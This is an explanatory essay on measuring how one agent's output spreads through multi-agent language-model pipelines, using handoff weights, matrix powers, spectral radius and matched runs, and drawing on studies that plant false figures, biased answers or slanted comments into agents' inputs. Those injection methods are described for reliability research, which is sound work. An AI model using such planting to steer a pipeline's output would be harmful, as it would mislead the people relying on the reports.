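# How far one agent's output travels through a multi-agent AI pipeline: estimating influence by number of handoffs

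## The question and the few ideas it needs

A multi-agent pipeline is a group of AI agents that work on one task and read some of each other's output. Each agent is a large language model with its own instructions and often its own tools, such as web search. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) counts agents that communicate through shared memory or a coordinator as well as those that exchange messages. Splitting the work lets each agent specialize, but a mistake in one agent's output can become part of another agent's input.

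Suppose a research agent looking into Boeing's finances reads on a web page that the company's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion. The true figure is $63.1 billion. The agent copies the wrong figure into its notes. An analyst agent, which sees only the notes, calculates that costs rose 8.3% over the year. A writer agent turns this into a paragraph about cost pressures and supply-chain trouble. A reviewer agent, which can't see the original filings, checks the text for internal consistency and approves it, and the report goes out. The figures and the four roles come from *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), although in that paper the first agent makes the number up instead of finding it on a web page.

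In any single run, a wrong number either reaches the report or doesn't, so we ask what share of wrong numbers reaches it on average over many runs. Singh and Pawar took 140 questions about company filings, altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, and counted how many remained after each later agent. With no checks between agents, their matching program found 96.8% of the altered figures in the first agent's output (it missed the rest because of mismatched units), 92.2% after the analyst, 65.9% after the writer and 60.7% after the reviewer.

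One way to get that last number is to run the whole pipeline hundreds of times. A method from network science takes less computation: measure how much influence passes through single handoffs, then calculate the rest. A handoff occurs when one agent's output enters another agent's context, which is the text a model works from when it writes. The distance between two agents is the smallest number of handoffs from one to the other, so the researcher and the reviewer are three handoffs apart.

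### Who reads whom

Singh and Pawar's pipeline is a chain in which each agent reads only the previous agent's output. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that such pipelines compress meaning at each handoff, and that an early omission can persist through every later stage without any component going back to the source.

In a hub, one central agent exchanges output with all the others, which do not read each other's output. The central agent is often an orchestrator that divides up the job, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes this kind of supervision as common, because it simplifies delegation and retries. Layered systems arrange agents in successive groups, each of which reads the previous group's output. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes layers that each perform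 a different transformation. Debates often use an everyone-to-everyone arrangement, where the agents answer separately, read all the other answers, revise their own and vote.

In a review loop, the writer revises a draft using the reviewer's comments and sends it back to the reviewer. A ring is a larger loop in which the last agent in a chain passes its output back to the first. Loops need special care because an agent's own mistake can return to it reworded by another agent.

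The shape of a pipeline determines how many handoffs separate its agents. In a chain of five agents, the first and last are four handoffs apart. In a hub, any two agents are at most two handoffs apart, and when every agent reads every other agent's output, the distance is always one. Real systems mix these shapes, and according to *MESA* (2026), widely used frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let developers declare them.

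### A table of handoff weights

To make a prediction from a diagram, we need a number for each handoff. The handoff weight is the change in the receiver's output per unit of change in the sender's output. If an extra $10 billion in the analyst's figures adds $5 billion to the writer's on average, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 1 passes the change on in full, a weight above 1 amplifies it, and a negative weight reverses its direction.

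Take three agents with invented weights. The analyst reads the researcher's notes (0.8). The writer reads the analyst's work (0.5) and also has the researcher's notes (0.1). The writer's draft goes back to the analyst for checking (0.2). The weight matrix *W* collects these in a table, with a row for each reader and a column for each agent whose output it reads:

| *W* | from Researcher | from Analyst | from Writer |
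|---|---|---|---|
| **to Researcher** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to Analyst** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **to Writer** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The entry in row *i*, column *j* is the direct effect of agent *j* on agent *i*. *The Decay of Impact with Network Distance in Linear Diffusion Processes* (Murray-Watters, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. *Centralities in complex networks* (Bovet and Makse, 2021) swaps the rows and columns, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before copying its formulas.

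A change in the researcher's notes can reach the writer in exactly two handoffs only by going through the analyst. The change shrinks to 0.8 of its original size at the analyst and then to half of that at the writer, so the fraction that reaches the writer by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40.

Multiplying the matrix by itself does this bookkeeping for every pair of agents at once. Take the writer's row and the researcher's column, multiply the matching entries and add them up: (0.1 × 0) + (0.5 × 0.8) + (0 × 0.1) = 0.40. Each product stands for a route through one possible go-between, and wherever a handoff is missing, a zero removes that route. The full result is:

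| *W*² | from Researcher | from Analyst | from Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **to Researcher** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **to Analyst** | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **to Writer** | 0.40 | 0 | 0.10 |

The two entries of 0.10 are round trips: analyst to writer to analyst, and writer to analyst to writer. In network science, a walk is any route along handoffs, even one that visits the same agent more than once, and a path is a walk that visits no agent twice. The entries in powers of *W* add up the contributions of all walks of a given length, including those that repeat agents. Multiplying by *W* once more makes the researcher-to-analyst entry 0.08, entirely from the walk researcher, analyst, writer, analyst (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2).

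The same rule applies to higher powers, so *W*ᵏ combines all the walks of exactly *k* handoffs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to calculate how errors spread among language-model agents in six kinds of workflow.

The total influence of one agent on another is the sum over all the walks between them. The researcher's influence on the writer is 0.1 directly and 0.40 through the analyst, or 0.5 before counting loops. Each trip round the analyst–writer loop adds a tenth of the previous term, so the total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.005 + …, or about 0.56. Most of this total comes through the analyst, even though the researcher is only one handoff from the writer.

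### What repeated multiplication does

Whether a sum like that settles down depends on what happens when *W* multiplies a change again and again. A more symmetrical example shows the pattern better. Agents A, B and C each read the other two, and every weight is 0.3. Push A's output by 1 unit and follow the change:

| Handoffs | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
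| 2 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.054 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.216 |

Each multiplication by *W* scales the sum by 0.6. The agents' shares also even out, and once they are equal, multiplying by *W* only scales the whole pattern by 0.6. A pattern that a matrix only rescales is called an eigenvector, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Here, if all three agents start at 1, each receives 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

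A matrix can have several eigenvalues, and this one also has −0.3, which belongs to patterns such as A rising, B falling by the same amount and C staying unchanged. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, here 0.6. It sets the long-run rate because patterns with eigenvalues of smaller absolute value die out faster.

Raising every weight to 0.6 increases the spectral radius to 1.2. The sums then run 1, 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and keep growing, although the diagram of who reads whom has not changed. The dividing line between decay and growth is a spectral radius of 1. In *An integrative dynamical perspective for graph theory*, Zamora-López and Gilson (2023) illustrate growth with tennis balls, where every ball on a node produces a new ball on each neighboring node at each step. In their eight-node example, one ball becomes two, then five, then eighteen.

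In the researcher–analyst–writer example, a change keeps a tenth of its size over each two-handoff trip round the loop. The spectral radius is the equivalent factor for one handoff, which is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32.

### The argument that influence fades

These ideas combine into an argument for attenuation, a fall in influence as the number of handoffs grows. It has four premises:

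1. Each handoff passes on a fixed share of a change.
2. Shares multiply along a route.
3. The contributions of different routes add.
4. The sum over all routes is finite.

The conclusion is that influence falls roughly exponentially with distance, so each extra handoff multiplies it by about the same fraction. If every handoff passes on 80% of the influence, the first agent's influence is 80% after one handoff, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four.

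This is simple arithmetic for a chain but, as Murray-Watters and colleagues point out, less obvious for more complex networks. Influence along any one walk weakens as the walk gets longer, but there are usually more long walks than short ones, and total influence includes them all. If the spectral radius is below 1, the weakening eventually outweighs the growth in the number of walks. Sociologists have used sums of this kind since Katz's 1953 index of social status, but language models differ from people in a friendship network, so each premise needs to be tested separately on agents.

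Some evidence supports the idea of a fixed share. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured how much an agent's stated support for a human value changed when the agents whose output it read changed theirs. They then disturbed the first layer of a layered system. The disturbance lasted through the layers for a value with a measured response of 0.98, but faded within the early rounds for one with a response of 0.28.

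Singh and Pawar's figures fit less well. Of the altered numbers that reached each handoff, 95% survived the first, 71% the second and 92% the third. Extrapolating from the first handoff alone would have predicted that 84% of the altered numbers would reach the end, but only 61% did. The writer's job is different from the analyst's, so a separate weight for each handoff would fix this particular problem.

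Separate weights help less with the result in *Lost Before Translation*, where Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 model calls in a row, all with the same instruction. On average, about a third of the article's 26 marked facts survived, but nearly all the loss came in the first 20 calls, and the text barely changed after that. If every call had kept the same share of the facts and the final total had been the same, about 81% would have been left after 20 calls. What a call removes seems to depend on what is left, and names lasted much better than percentages and hedges.

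Multiplying weights along a route can also fail. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) built a ring of five copies of one model and replaced one copy's answer with an openly sexist one. About 14% of final decisions changed when the biased answer was one handoff from the final decision, and about 28% changed when it was two handoffs away. They suggest that the last agent can spot explicit bias when it arrives directly, but not after the agent in between has paraphrased it. If that is right, the weight of a handoff depends on the message's earlier path, which a simple product of weights doesn't account for.

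Adding the chances for each route can give an impossible probability. *Comparing Probabilistic Influence-Spreading Centralities to Commonly-Used Centrality Measures* (2026) explains that when the weights are probabilities, a matrix power adds up the probabilities of the individual walks. If two routes each have a 70% chance of carrying a false figure into the report, the sum is 140%. The sum is a better estimate when the chances are small.

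A pipeline that stops after a set number of model calls has finitely many routes, so its sum is always finite, though it can be very large. If a loop can run indefinitely, the sum is finite only when the spectral radius is below 1.

### Influence is not the error rate

All of this concerns the influence of one source. It doesn't predict how reliable the whole system will be, because one can rise while the other falls.

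Suppose each agent in a chain passes on 80% of the errors it receives and adds 0.1 new errors per report on average. A report contains 0.1 errors after the first agent, 0.18 after the second, and about 0.30 after the fourth. The first agent's contribution falls from 0.1 to 0.05, so its influence fades as the argument predicts even though the reports get worse. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) models this with random noise, which builds up along a chain and partly cancels when an agent averages several inputs. The model predicts that averaging over four agents gives half the error of a chain, which is close to what the experiments found.

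Errors can also rise when agents have almost no influence on each other. Kim and colleagues tested an "independent" design in which the workers never read each other's outputs and a final step only joins them together. On a Minecraft planning task, this design failed 83% of the time, against 43% for a single agent. Kim and colleagues call the ratio of two such failure rates "error amplification", which is unrelated to a handoff weight above 1.

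To isolate influence, experimenters compare matched runs, which are identical except that one contains the planted error. Chataigner and colleagues used the same random seeds in both runs. In a chain of five agents that all used the same Gemma model, a biased answer from the fourth agent changed up to 20% of the final decisions. Many of these changes cancelled out, so a standard measure of the gap between men's and women's error rates hardly moved, and an auditor who checked only that gap would have concluded that the chain was robust.

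A pipeline that loses a lot of information can still preserve its errors. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had models pass a twelve-fact brief through six handoffs. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts, while a small, weak one kept only 61–82%, depending on the message format. Zeng then replaced a correct name with a wrong one halfway along the weak model's chains, wherever the correct name had survived that far. The wrong name lasted to the end in 83–100% of cases.

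Where an error starts also matters. Average accuracy fell by roughly 2–4 percentage points when Yu and colleagues planted factual errors in one agent's input, and by 16–27 when they planted them in the task material that the agents shared. If every agent in the Boeing pipeline had read the bad web page, the false figure would have started in four places, and distance would have offered much less protection.

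## Drawing the graph of who reads whose output

We have to identify a handoff before we can give it a weight, and design diagrams leave many handoffs out. They usually show the order in which agents run, or which agents may contact each other, but influence depends on the text each model had in its context when it wrote. A framework's configuration specifies only which messages are possible, so *MESA*'s method keeps a channel only if an agent consumed the message before the workflow produced its result. To find those messages, we need the execution log, which is the software's record of a run.

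Given a log, the procedure has four steps:

1. List every model call in the run, in order, and make each one a node (a point in the graph).
2. For each call, find the full text that the model received.
3. If an earlier call's output, or part of it, appears in that text, draw an arrow from the earlier call to this one. Network scientists call the arrow an edge.
4. Add a node for anything else that several calls read, such as a source document or a shared file.

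Ordinary monitoring software can supply much of this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what programs do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* uses "span" to mean the record of one call to a model, and these records cover step 1. For step 2, documentation from the monitoring company Honeycomb describes a field that holds the chat history or prompts the model received. It also explains how to store large inputs elsewhere and filter out sensitive ones, so a log can list every call but lack the text needed for step 3.

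A log that contains only outputs shows little more than the order of the calls. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) notes that logs give a chronology, but that a graph is needed to work out which steps depended on which. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding which agent caused a failure, therefore records everything each agent received at each step, along with its output.

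Step 3 needs some care when software edits text between calls. If the software cuts an output to its first page, the arrow stays, probably with a lower weight. If a model summarizes the conversation so far, summarizing is also a model call and needs its own node, which adds a handoff to every route through it.

Some arrows rest on better evidence than others. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) labels an arrow "observed" if the log records the access, "declared" if someone added extra logging to capture it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. The weakest assumption is that every step used every earlier step. This gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 arrows for *n* steps, or 190 for a run of 20 steps, so the graph depends only on the number of steps. In six collections of runs whose logs recorded accesses, the typical graph had between 0.1% and 1.8% of that maximum.

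Even an observed arrow shows only that a model had access to an output, which it may have ignored. This does little harm to estimates of influence, because a handoff that changes nothing will get a weight near zero when somebody measures it. A missing arrow is worse, because nobody will measure that handoff.

Even a carefully drawn graph may predict little by itself. Zhao used four summaries of each graph, such as the length of its longest chain, to predict which runs would fail. Zhao then rewired the arrows so that each step depended on the same number of earlier steps, but on different ones. After correction for multiple tests, the real graphs did not predict failure clearly better than the rewired ones in any of the six collections. The test was coarse, because this rewiring can't change two of the four summaries and the arrows had no weights, but the result is a reason to check a graph's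 predictions before relying on them.

### One node per agent or one per call

This example pipeline has five agents, and the weights on its handoffs are invented. A reader makes notes on some company filings, an analyst works from the notes, a writer drafts a report, a reviewer corrects the draft, and a publisher formats the corrected copy and posts it. Each of these four handoffs has a weight of 0.6. The writer also sees the reader's notes (0.3), and the reviewer can send the corrected copy back to the writer for another draft (0.5).

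```
  +--------------0.3---------------+
  |                                v
Reader --0.6--> Analyst --0.6--> Writer --0.6--> Reviewer --0.6--> Publisher
                                   ^                |
                                   +------0.5-------+
```

This is the agent graph, which has one node per agent. The shortcut from reader to writer makes the reader three handoffs from the publisher instead of four. It also raises the fraction of a change in the notes that reaches the writer's first draft, from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 through the analyst alone to 0.66.

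The unrolled graph has one node per model call. If the reviewer returns the draft once, the writer and the reviewer each run twice, and the five agents become seven calls:

| Call | Outputs in its context (weight) |
|---|---|
| 1. Reader | none |
| 2. Analyst | Reader (0.6) |
| 3. Writer, first draft | Reader (0.3), Analyst (0.6) |
| 4. Reviewer, first check | First draft (0.6) |
| 5. Writer, second draft | Reader (0.3), Analyst (0.6), First check (0.5) |
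| 6. Reviewer, second check | Second draft (0.6) |
| 7. Publisher | Second check (0.6) |

Every arrow runs from an earlier call to a later one, so the unrolled graph has no loops.

The table also shows what the writer reads the second time, which the agent graph does not. Here the writer gets the notes and the analysis again, along with the corrected copy. If the reader's output changes by 1 unit, the first draft changes by 0.66, the first check by 0.396, and the second draft by 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.396 = 0.858. If the writer had only the corrected copy, the agent graph would be the same, but the second draft would change by 0.198.

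Yu and colleagues use one node per call and lay out each round of feedback in the order it ran. They estimate each call's response separately, so a second draft can have different weights from the first. This seems wise because later calls in Ghafouri and Ferrara's chain removed far less than early ones.

An agent that keeps its conversation history between calls also reads its own earlier output. *QueenBee* (Tian, Yao and Cui, 2026), a system that designs communication plans for teams of agents, represents this in a graph with one node per agent per round. "Communication" arrows run from each sender to its recipients in the next round, and "state" arrows run from each agent to itself in the next round. In an agent graph, a state arrow becomes an arrow from an agent to itself, which is a nonzero entry on the diagonal of *W*. QueenBee's plans are programs that can choose recipients based on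 what an agent has received so far, so the exact graph may be unknown until the run is over.

A single round can also contain several handoffs. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses separate arrows for messages within a round and messages from the previous round. If three debaters answer at once, each has read only the previous round's answers, but if they answer in turn, the third has already read two new answers, and a mistake can pass through all three in one round.

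Agent graphs can also contain routes that no information could have taken. Suppose an analyst sends a table to a fact-checker, then receives a forecast from an economist. The agent graph contains a walk from economist to analyst to fact-checker, even though the forecast arrived too late to affect the check. The unrolled graph represents the analyst's two calls as separate nodes, so it doesn't contain this route.

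The agent graph is still useful because it is small and can represent loops that run any number of times. When the number of rounds is fixed, the unrolled graph is safer. If the reviewer returns the draft in 40% of runs, we can draw one graph for those runs and one for the rest, then average the two predictions with weights of 40% and 60%.

### Documents, files and memories

A source document that several agents read gets one node, with an arrow to each call that had it in context. The task prompt is usually such a source. Without this node, two agents that copied the same wrong figure from the same page look as if one had influenced the other. Yu and colleagues likewise let a shared source enter separately at each agent that receives it.

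Shared files need nodes because agents can influence each other through them without exchanging a message. If the analyst saves a table to a folder and the reviewer opens it, the analyst's output enters the reviewer's context as if the analyst had sent it. Zhao draws files and database rows as nodes that steps read and write. The route from analyst to file to reviewer has two arrows but counts as one handoff, since the file stores the text without rewriting it. We can give the arrow into the file a weight of 1 and put the handoff weight on the arrow out of it.

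Files also change during a run. Zhao gives the example of a booking agent that reads a price and holds a reservation, but the price may be out of date by the time the agent confirms the booking. An unrolled graph should therefore have a separate node for each version of a file. Otherwise, an edit made at the end of the run appears to influence calls that read the file at the start.

Logs don't always record which reads an agent used. In one set of database tasks where they didn't, Zhao linked each important write to every earlier read and described the result as an upper bound. Long-term memory works like a shared file, except that its arrows can lead from one run into the next.

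### Chains that are not chains

A pipeline is a chain of influence only if each agent reads the previous agent's output and nothing from further back, though developers often use "chain" for any pipeline whose agents run one after another. Common software defaults let agents read further back. According to *Handoffs*, a documentation page for OpenAI's agent-building kit, an agent that takes over a task sees the entire previous conversation unless the developer sets a filter. *Multi Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, describes much the same default, except that Inspect removes each agent's system messages (its standing instructions). Both pages use "handoff" for this transfer of a whole conversation, a narrower meaning than the one used here.

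Inspect also lets one agent call another as a tool, and then the second agent sees a single piece of text. Two systems with identical diagrams can therefore have different graphs. One of Inspect's examples is a research agent that runs a planner, a searcher and a writer in that order. The code passes the whole conversation along, so the writer can read the planner's output directly, and the distance between them is one rather than the two it would be in a chain.

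When context accumulates like this, Zhao's formula for the maximum number of arrows gives the actual number of handoffs. Seven agents have 21 handoffs instead of six, and every later agent is one handoff from the first.

Accumulated context can make an early agent's influence much greater than it would be in a true chain. Suppose every handoff has a weight of 0.3. In a true chain, the first agent's influence on the seventh is 0.3⁶, about 0.0007. With accumulated context it is 0.3 × 1.3⁵, about 1.1, because a change in the first agent's output reaches the seventh directly and also through every combination of agents in between. The 1.1 is likely too high, since an agent that reads six outputs probably gives each one less weight than it would give a single output. Even so, there is no reason to expect influence to shrink by a fixed fraction with each place in the line when context accumulates.

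*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 500 cascades on ten topics, half with two agents and half with three. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse-supported claims. In the three-agent cascades, this score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, which the paper attributes to agents deleting or overcorrecting sound material along with the errors.

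Each agent received the original prompt and all the earlier outputs, so the third agent was one handoff from the first. Dividing 0.272 by 0.422 to get 0.64 therefore doesn't show that about 80% of an error's influence survives each of two handoffs. The score also covers every badly supported claim in an answer, including new ones, so it measures the overall error level. A reader could still infer a chain from one of the paper's equations, in which each agent's score depends only on the previous agent's score and the prompt.

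Some of the original fall reflects which model went last. The paper's average for GPT-5.3 equals its average for first agents, and its average for Llama-3-70B equals its average for third agents, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in these runs and Llama always went third. In a separate comparison of all six possible orders, the final score was 0.263 or 0.271 with Llama last, and 0.326 or 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Revision probably helped too, because GPT-5.3 scored better when it went last than when it went first.

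Jamshidi and colleagues come closer to following individual errors by matching claims between consecutive answers. Agents corrected 35% of the claims, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. The share of errors left unchanged fell from 24.7% between the first and second agents to 17.9% between the second and third. It is still unclear how far an error travelled, because the third agent had both earlier answers in its context and could have taken an error from either.

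The experimental design also includes chains of five and seven agents, and chains with an error planted in an early output. The paper describes these as tests of whether errors persist and whether correction levels off, but it reports figures only for chains of two and three agents, and none for the planted errors. Such tests could show whether repeated revision removes an error that later agents can still see, but not how influence declines over six handoffs, because an error planted in the first output enters all six later contexts directly. Measuring that decline would take a true chain, like the one in which Singh and Pawar planted their false figures.

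## Measuring how much a single handoff passes on

We measure how much a handoff passes on by changing the sender's output, keeping the rest of the receiver's input the same, and seeing how much the receiver's output changes. Language models make this harder because they rarely write the same thing twice, even when given the same input.

### Comparing matched runs

For the handoff from analyst to writer in the Boeing pipeline, the procedure is:

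1. Run the pipeline as far as the analyst and save everything that the writer would read.
2. Copy that input and plant an error in the analyst's part of the copy, such as costs of $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion.
3. Run the writer many times on each version.
4. Score the outputs, average the scores for each version, and take the difference.
5. Divide by the size of the planted change.

The planted change here is $8.1 billion. If the cost figure in the writer's text rises by $5.7 billion on average, the weight is 5.7 ÷ 8.1, or about 0.70.

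If we plant the error upstream of the sender, we also have to measure how much the sender's output changes. Suppose a false figure planted in the researcher's notes appears in 80% of the analyst's outputs and 56% of the writer's, and never appears in either when it isn't planted. The weight from analyst to writer is 0.56 ÷ 0.80 = 0.70, but only if the writer can't see the notes. If it can, the 56% includes errors that came directly from the notes. It is also safer to average over runs before dividing, because the ratio can be huge and meaningless in a run where the sender's output barely changes.

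Matched runs can drift apart quickly. In one test in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), the experimenters removed the action a web-browsing agent had chosen and let it carry on. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs, and the pages it had reached in the two runs shared only about half their words. It is therefore best to split the run just before the handoff we want to measure. Zeng did this by forking each relay at the message that received the wrong name, so both branches had identical histories. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a similar method for agents that use tools. The method restores the situation before one action, replaces the action, and compares five continuations with five from the original action.

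Runs with identical histories can still differ by chance. According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), models that run on a provider's servers can respond differently to the same input even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of rounding and the way servers group requests. A model on a local machine with a fixed seed did replay exactly. For hosted models, we need a third set of runs that repeats the clean version unchanged, so that we don't mistake ordinary variation for influence. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) calls this a replica control and notes that several earlier methods for replaying text lacked one.

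A number can look like a handoff weight even when no matched run was used to measure it. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had agents evaluate each other's work and adjust their preferences among five problem-solving strategies. The "contagion coefficient" is the distance an agent's preferences moved over 20 rounds, divided by the size of its starting preferences. The formula doesn't include the evaluator's preferences, and the agent adjusts after every round whoever is judging, so the coefficient would be positive even if the evaluator's preferences had no effect. The matrix of coefficients had a larger spectral radius when every evaluator had neutral instructions (1.498) than when they had different preferences (1.299). Liu attributes this to tendencies that copies of one model share. That may be right, but the coefficient can't separate shared tendencies from movement that would have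 happened anyway.

More runs make the estimate more precise, but with diminishing returns. Yu and colleagues repeatedly re-estimated each agent's response from different numbers of measurements. With 100 measurements, the estimates spread over about a fifth of the range they covered with five, and another 50 narrowed the spread only slightly. This roughly follows the square-root rule, where halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

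### Three ways to score the change

The score in step 4 can be the probability of adoption, a position on a numerical scale, or a graded difference in content.

To measure adoption, we count how often the receiver asserts the false claim in each version and take the difference, because some models would have made the same mistake unprompted. The result depends on what counts as asserting the claim. Zeng's survival rate of 83–100% counts every final message that still contained the wrong name. The rate was only 76–86% when a stronger model read the final messages and answered a question about the name. Counting adoptions also misses other influence, such as when a writer drops the false cost figure but keeps the analyst's gloomy tone.

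A numeric scale picks up smaller changes. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, Yang (2026) asked models for opinions from 0 to 100, varied the opinion of one neighboring agent, and fitted a line to the replies. The slope of the line, which is a handoff weight, was 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.18 for GPT-5.5, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.43 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A 10-point change in the neighbor's opinion therefore moved Claude's by 1.5 points and DeepSeek's by 4.3. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

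Changing the kind of message made a large difference. When the neighbor gave an argument in prose instead of a number, GPT-5.5's weight rose to 0.35 and DeepSeek's fell to 0.27. Five neighbors who held the same view had a combined weight of 0.42 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.5, whereas adding up five separately measured weights would have predicted 0.75 and 0.90. In groups that argued in prose, DeepSeek hardly moved, although it had the highest weight with a single neighbor. A weight measured in isolation may therefore be badly wrong for a receiver that normally reads several agents, so it is better to measure it with the usual messages in place.

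An average position on a scale also hides how individual runs differ. An average shift of half a step could mean that every run moved a little or that a few moved a long way, and moves in opposite directions cancel out.

Many outputs, such as a paragraph of analysis, have no natural scale. Yu and colleagues had a language model compare the outputs of matched runs and score the difference from 0 to 1 for each type of error. This score doesn't distinguish a corrected error from a worsened one, so they scored the severity of errors separately. Both the usefulness and the accuracy of the scores depend on the model that judges them. Its agreement with reference scores from two stronger models was 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect agreement. This check doesn't cover their main predictions, which used an earlier scoring method.

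*Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) describes a measure that needs no judge. The test keeps the receiver's original text fixed, replaces the text upstream of it with text from another run, and calculates how probable the original text is before and after the swap. If the original text becomes less probable, the upstream text was probably influencing it. The result is measured in probability per token (a word or piece of a word), so unlike a shift on a common scale, it can't be multiplied along a route.

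### Ten comments in a three-agent chain

The clearest measurements of consecutive handoffs come from *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, by Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026). The study used 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaign, in which voters decided whether to remove officials before their terms ended. The cases covered 31 legislators and one mayor. For each case, an agent judged whether the official should be removed, on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), and gave a confidence level and a short reason. Hsu and colleagues rescaled the judgments to run from −1 to +1, so one step on the original scale is a third of a point.

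Every agent read the same background from Wikipedia and the officials' Facebook posts. The first agent also read ten real comments from the social network Threads, most of them in favor of recall. The second agent saw the first agent's judgment but not the comments, and the third saw only the second's. Hsu and colleagues also ran matched chains without the comments. They used nine combinations of three 2025 models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose these models because their training data ended before the recall votes, although Claude's cutoff of July 2025 leaves little margin before the first vote on July 26.

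| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent | Share passed on at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments mostly for recall | +0.171 | +0.105 | +0.078 | 0.61, then 0.74 |
| Comments mostly against recall | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.047 | 0.88, then 0.81 |

The first agent moved about half a step in favor of recall, and a little under half of that shift remained at the third agent. The ratios for the anti-recall comments are much less reliable because the first agent's shift was small and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). Only the anti-recall comments were filtered for quality, so the two sets also differ in more than direction.

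The two pro-recall ratios differ, but three agents are too few to rule out a constant ratio. If each handoff had passed on 67.5% of the shift, the values would have been 0.171, 0.115 and 0.078, which match the first and third measurements and differ from the second by 0.010. Hsu and colleagues report no margins of error for the ratios. They used one random seed, one language, one political topic and one chain shape, and say that longer chains would directly test whether the ratio is constant.

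The size of the shift depended heavily on which model read the comments. Claude moved by 0.28, GPT-4.1 by 0.17 and Gemini by 0.07. The order of the models in the chain made no detectable difference, though this finding depends on the matched runs. When Hsu and colleagues compared each agent with its own judgment from the evidence alone, order seemed to matter (*p* = 0.001), but the same differences appeared in chains where no agent had read any comments, so the comments didn't cause them.

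The effect on the first agent wasn't proportional to the amount of planted text either. Fifty comments moved the agent less than ten did, and ten extreme comments moved it about twice as far as ten mild ones (0.205 against 0.104). A weight measured with one planted error may not hold for a bigger or more vivid one.

Counting adopted claims would have missed nearly all of this influence. A GPT-4.1 judge found that only 4.9% of the agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments. The other 95.1% still came with an average shift of 0.147. The reasons did become more negative in tone, which may be how the comments influenced the agents.

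In another version, all three agents read the comments. The second and third agents then shifted by about 0.12 on average, 0.032 more than when only the first agent had read them. If the effects simply added together, with reading the comments moving an agent by 0.171 and the handoffs adding their usual shares, the average shift would have been about 0.33. An agent that has already read the comments seems to get little extra from another agent's judgment based on the same comments.

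### Does re-reading the evidence explain the decline?

Hsu and colleagues think the shift shrinks because each agent goes back to the evidence and moves the inherited judgment toward its own reading. They call this re-anchoring.

Re-anchoring alone is compatible with a fixed ratio. Suppose an agent gives 70% weight to the judgment it inherits and 30% to its own reading, much as people do in Friedkin and Johnsen's model of opinion change. Its own reading is −0.2. If it inherits −0.2, it answers −0.2. If the comments have moved the inherited judgment to +0.1, it answers 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.01. The inherited judgment rose by 0.30 and the answer by 0.21, or 70% as much. The agent's own reading is the same in both runs, so it drops out when we subtract. If every agent averages this way, influence declines exponentially with the number of handoffs.

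The ratio stops being fixed if the agent corrects a different share of large disagreements than of small ones. Hsu and colleagues looked at the 366 handoffs where the inherited judgment differed from the receiver's own reading. The average correction was 0.128 when the two were one step apart and 0.222 when they were three or more steps apart. In the paper's abstract, agents discount an inherited judgment "in proportion" to its distance from their own. These figures show a correction that grows much more slowly than the distance:

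| Disagreement | Average correction | Share corrected | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (0.333) | 0.128 | 38% | 62% |
| Three steps or more (at least 1.0) | 0.222 | 22% or less | 78% or more |

These percentages assume that the corrections are on the rescaled −1 to +1 range. This seems right because the paper reports average disagreements of 0.58 and 0.55 for handoffs where the judgments differed, and any such disagreement would be at least 1 on the original scale. If 0.128 and 0.222 were already shares of the disagreement, they would also be hard to reconcile with the reported overall average of 24%.

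A judgment far from the receiver's own therefore keeps more of its influence than one close to it. Between one step and three, the disagreement grows by at least 0.667 and the correction by only 0.094, so agents correct at most about 14% of the extra distance. If the comments push a sender that already disagrees with the receiver, more of the push should get through than if the two had agreed at the start. However, this compares different handoffs, and nobody varied the distance experimentally.

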